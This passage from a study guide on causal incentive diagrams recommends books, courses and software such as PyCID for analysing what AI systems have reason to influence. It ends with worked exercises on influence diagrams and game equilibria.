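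The stories were written to match the graphs, so recovering these graphs is closer to reading comprehension than to drawing a graph for a new system. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would give the tutoring program the two nodes for confidence that it needs.

Similarly, playing games well is weak evidence that a model can derive an equilibrium. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new two-player card games and solved 27 of them exactly. The best models broke even against equilibrium play, and 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's scored decisions were as good as any alternative. But the models typically didn't randomise as an equilibrium requires. In the audit example, a provider that always stays honest also does as well as possible against a customer who audits 40% of the time. The two policies still aren't an equilibrium, because the customer would stop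 auditing. Setting up the game is a separate skill, and *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes it as still challenging for language models, particularly when players have imperfect information, though models have improved since then.

Learners don't need a language model to read a given graph. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) points out that an ordinary graph algorithm can find which variables to control for once the graph is available. Learners still need their own judgement to choose the arrows and to notice when a question has no answer. It also helps to know enough to test a language model's reply, for instance by removing an arrow that ought to change the answer and asking again.

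### Which questions easy entry favours

Easy entry may draw people to the questions the tools can answer instead of the ones that matter. A student can take a known criterion, vary the kind of diagram and try to prove a new theorem without looking at any real system. Finding out whether a deployed recommender changes its users' opinions takes much longer and may not produce a theorem. A field that attracts people through the criteria could also neglect what they leave out, such as the size of an incentive and the effects of training.

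A notation can also draw attention to a question people have been avoiding. In *Having the Right Tool*, Druzdzel and Glymour (1995) argued for teaching research design with causal graphs because the word "cause" had practically disappeared from statistics textbooks, although causal questions had driven much of the early history of probability. Incentive diagrams may similarly prompt an engineer to ask, for the first time, what a reward gives a system an incentive to influence.

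Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The risk is probably smaller for newcomers who start by trying to draw a system they know well, since they will soon meet questions the criteria can't answer.

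## Books, courses and software

A newcomer can start on the main papers after two books on causality and a few chapters on games. Causal Incentives, the working group behind many of the papers on incentive diagrams, recommends three books on causality in this order:

1. ***The Book of Why*** (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) is for general readers and assumes almost no mathematics. Chapter 1 introduces the three levels of causal questions, chapter 8 covers counterfactuals, and chapter 9 covers direct and indirect effects. Readers in a hurry can skip the history in between.
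2. ***Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer*** (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) assumes elementary probability and has plenty of exercises. All four chapters matter. Chapter 2 teaches d-separation, chapter 3 interventions and chapter 4 counterfactuals.
3. ***Causality*** (Pearl, second edition, 2009) is the most detailed, and the working group warns that it isn't an easy read. It singles out chapters 1, 3 and 7. Chapter 3 explains when one can calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data, and chapter 7 gives the formal theory of counterfactuals.

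Most people can stop after the *Primer* and consult chapter 7 of *Causality* when they don't understand a definition in a paper. Chapter 3 is mainly useful for estimating effects from a platform's logs.

*Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) is an alternative to the *Primer* for readers who know some machine learning. MIT Press published it as an open-access book. Chapters 3 and 6 cover structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals. Much of the rest is about inferring a graph from data. Incentive analysts rarely do this, because they usually draw the graph from what they know about the system.

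The 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning by Bareinboim and colleagues suits readers who already know reinforcement learning. Its second section reviews causal models, and its third restates policy learning in causal terms. The sixth, on which variables an agent should set and which it should observe, is the closest to incentive analysis. But the introduction is meant to help agents learn good policies, so it doesn't replace the papers on what an agent with a good policy has reason to influence.

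Brady Neal recorded a free lecture course, *Introduction to Causal Inference*, in 2020 and wrote a draft textbook to go with it. Matthew Jackson, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham teach *Game Theory* on Coursera. Coursera has changed its terms for free access several times, so the graded exercises may not be free. For background on AI safety, the working group suggests the AGI Safety Fundamentals Course and the ML Safety Course.

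### Games and contracts

Three textbooks cover the necessary game theory and contract theory at different levels: *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994), *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) and *The Theory of Incentives* (Laffont and Martimort, 2002).

| Book | What it assumes | Chapters to read | Use in incentive analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham and Leyton-Brown | Basic probability and some computer science | 3, 5 and 6 | Representing games and computing equilibria |
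| Osborne and Rubinstein | Comfort with proofs | 2, 3, 6, 11 and 12 | Exact definitions of each kind of equilibrium |
| Laffont and Martimort | Calculus and constrained optimisation | 2, 4 and 5 | Hidden information, hidden action and multiple tasks |

Shoham and Leyton-Brown is the best game theory textbook to start with, partly because chapter 6 covers multi-agent influence diagrams. Osborne and Rubinstein is better for checking a definition or learning to prove results about equilibria. Both books have been available as free electronic copies on their authors' websites.

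Laffont and Martimort's book is the hardest of the three, and a reader interested mainly in diagrams can leave it until last. For anyone designing rewards, at least the part of chapter 5 on agents with several tasks is worth reading, because a designer can face that problem without paying wages.

### From textbooks to incentive diagrams

The working group describes its blog sequence *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* as an accessible overview of its work. The sequence builds on a tutorial the group gave at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which has slides and a video online. The posts are the easier place to begin, and *Agent Incentives* is the natural paper to read next. The group lists two earlier papers, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, as superseded by *Agent Incentives*. *Reasoning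 about Causality in Games* is best read after the chapters on games.

The 2025 tutorial by Vonk and colleagues is more practical, and lists what a modeller has to find out before using each kind of model. Every game needs the players' payoffs. A game tree also needs to show what each player knows at each decision, and a Bayesian game, in which players have private characteristics, needs probabilities for those characteristics. The tutorial also warns against "double dipping", which means using the same data to find a causal graph and then to estimate effects on it. This can make the estimates look more certain than they are.

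One of its examples is good practice in distinguishing observation from intervention. A deterrer is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it sends an adversary either an explicit or a vague warning. The deterrer's payoff is 1 if the adversary doesn't attack. If the adversary attacks, the payoff is 0 for a strong deterrer and −1 for a weak one. In the equilibrium the tutorial examines, only strong deterrers send explicit warnings, and the adversary attacks weak deterrers but not strong ones, whatever the warning. The average payoff among deterrers who send an explicit warning is therefore 1. But if allies force every deterrer to send one, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

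The tutorial's other examples are worth checking. The table for its Bayesian game swaps, without explanation, the two payoffs that its first game gives for an attack on a bluffing deterrer. The printed equilibrium, in which the adversary never attacks and the deterrer bluffs, is correct for that table. It would not be an equilibrium with the original payoffs, because the adversary would gain by attacking.

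Vonk and colleagues leave out counterfactuals, because they are unsure how useful these are in practice, and interventions that agents know about before choosing their policies. Readers will therefore need the working group's papers to learn about instrumental control incentives and how to predict the way agents adapt to a new rule.

A neighbouring field studies how to estimate causal effects when the people in a study have their own incentives, as when patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. *Causal inference under incentives* (Harris, 2024) gives an annotated list of ten papers. One, by Miller and colleagues, shows that designing incentives for people to improve, rather than just raise their scores, is at least as hard as working out which way the arrows point in a causal graph.

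### A first program

Causal Incentives' *PyCID* is a free Python library for building influence diagrams, finding optimal policies and equilibria, and applying the graphical criteria. This program builds the recommender that chooses between a calm and a polarising post, using the click rates from the original table:

```python
import pycid
from pycid.analyze.instrumental_control_incentive import admits_ici

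cid = pycid.CID(
    [("D", "O"), ("D", "U"), ("O", "U")],
    decisions=["D"],
    utilities=["U"])

rates = [[0.3, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6]]

cid.add_cpds(
    D=[0, 1],                     # 0 = calm, 1 = polarising
    O=lambda D: D,                # 0 = moderate, 1 = stirred
    U=lambda D, O: rates[D][O])   # expected clicks

cid.impute_optimal_policy()
print(round(cid.expected_utility({}), 2))
print(round(cid.expected_utility({}, intervention={"O": 0}), 2))
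print(admits_ici(cid, "D", "O"))
```

The expected output is:

```
0.6
0.2
True
```

The first number is the click rate under the optimal policy, which is to show the polarising post. The second is the click rate if the recommender still shows that post but every user's opinion stays moderate. The last line shows that the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. That test uses only the graph's arrows, so the first two lines are needed to show that the incentive exists in this model.

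The second line equals the nested counterfactual only because a calm post affects every user's opinion in the same way.

### What PyCID can't do

Hammond and colleagues describe PyCID as covering the first two levels of Pearl's hierarchy, so it has no general function for counterfactuals. In a small model, users can work around this by adding the noise terms as nodes and making two copies of the other variables, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Both copies depend on the same noise nodes.

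PyCID's incentive tests work only for diagrams with a single decision, so they don't include the criterion that van Merwijk and colleagues proved for several decisions. Every variable must have finitely many values. PyCID doesn't learn a graph from data or detect missing arrows.

PyCID can find equilibria in games with several agents, including equilibria in which agents randomise. It relies on Gambit, an older program for solving games, to find these, as Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* shows. To find subgame perfect equilibria, PyCID first converts the diagram into a game tree, so solving large games soon becomes impractical.

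The current version of PyCID, 0.8.2, came out on 19 September 2023, according to GitPedia's *Pycid*. Development seems to have stopped since then. Ecosyste.ms' *pycid*, a page in an index of open-source software, lists 14 open issues, no pull requests in the past year and 41 downloads in the past month.

PyCID needs Python 3.8 or later, but its developers packaged the last release with Python 3.9, so that is the safest version to use. PyCID builds on the pgmpy library, and one earlier release required an old version of pgmpy because newer ones caused bugs, so it is best to install PyCID in its own virtual environment. Its four tutorial notebooks also open in a browser through Google Colab.

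Code from older tutorials may need two changes. Since version 0.7, the arguments of each function must match the parents' names exactly, including capitalisation. In version 0.8, the `"enumpure"` option of `get_ne` replaced the separate functions for finding pure-strategy equilibria.

### Other software

Someone who only wants to solve single-agent influence diagrams could use pyAgrum. Its documentation page, *Inference for Influence Diagram*, shows that it can check whether a diagram is solvable before calculating the best decisions. Solving a diagram with and without an information link also gives the value of the observation that the link represents.

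For games, Gambit suits small examples with known payoffs, such as the job market, because it computes equilibria directly. It works with payoff tables and game trees, not influence diagrams. OpenSpiel, from Google DeepMind, is a collection of games and learning algorithms. It is more useful for testing whether agents that learn by playing approach an equilibrium, but it requires more programming experience.

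For causal models without decisions, pgmpy is good for building a network and calculating probabilities after an observation or an intervention. DoWhy is better for estimating an effect from data. *Causal Reasoning in Software Quality Assurance* (2024) describes DoWhy's four steps: model the problem, identify what to estimate, estimate it, and run tests that might refute the estimate. DoWhy 0.8 added structural causal models and what-if analysis, according to its release notes (*github py-why/dowhy v0.8*). Neither library is designed to find an agent's optimal policy, so they are most useful for checking the causal part of a diagram before adding the agent.

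### Three exercises

**1. A clinic's booking system.** It rains on half of all days, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. Patients miss 70% of appointments in rain and 20% in dry weather. The system sees the forecast and decides whether to double-book a slot. If it double-books, it earns 1 when the first patient stays away and loses 1 when she comes. If it doesn't double-book, it earns 0. Which incentives does the graph admit, and how much would the system gain by seeing the actual weather?

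A correct answer has the path forecast ← weather → attendance → utility, with arrows from the forecast to the decision and from the decision to the utility. The graph admits value of information for the forecast, the weather and attendance. It admits response incentives on the forecast and the weather but not on attendance, which can't affect the decision. It admits no instrumental control incentive on any of the three, because the decision doesn't affect them.

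After a forecast of rain, 60% of patients stay away, so double-booking earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After a dry forecast, 30% stay away and the system should not double-book, so it earns 0.1 on average. A system that saw the weather itself would double-book only in rain and average 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, so seeing the weather is worth 0.1. A good answer includes the point that the forecast is worth nothing to a system that sees the weather.

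**2. Warnings from an unknown deterrer.** The deterrer again sends an explicit or vague warning, but the adversary now sees only the warning. The adversary gets 1 for attacking a weak deterrer, −1000 for attacking a strong one and 0 for holding back. What happens in equilibrium, and what happens if allies force every deterrer to send an explicit warning?

A correct answer first shows that the adversary never attacks in equilibrium. Half of all deterrers are strong, so at least one of the warnings they send must come from a strong deterrer at least half of the time. The adversary does not attack after that warning. Since any deterrer can send it, none will send a warning that risks an attack, and every deterrer gets 1.

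If the adversary knows that the allies have forced the warning, it learns nothing from it and does not attack, so the average payoff is still 1. If the adversary has already fixed its policy, the average depends on the equilibrium, so a single number is an incomplete answer. In one Nash equilibrium, every deterrer sends a vague warning and the adversary would attack after an explicit one. Forcing explicit warnings then gives an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5.

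**3. A game without an equilibrium.** Prove that the game with the forgetful agent, described earlier, has no Nash equilibrium if the agent randomises separately at each choice. The agent loses 2 if its two choices differ. If they match, it loses 1 when the opponent guesses correctly and wins 1 otherwise. The game is zero-sum.

A correct proof has three steps:

1. The opponent must randomise. If it always guessed left, the agent would always go right, and the opponent would then do better by guessing right.
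2. The opponent randomises only if the agent is as likely to go left twice as right twice. Let p and q be the chances of going left at the first and second choice. Then pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so p + q = 1.
3. The agent's choices now differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. Its wins and losses from matching choices cancel out on average, so it expects −1 or less. By always going in the direction that the opponent guesses less often, it would expect at least 0, so it would change its policy.
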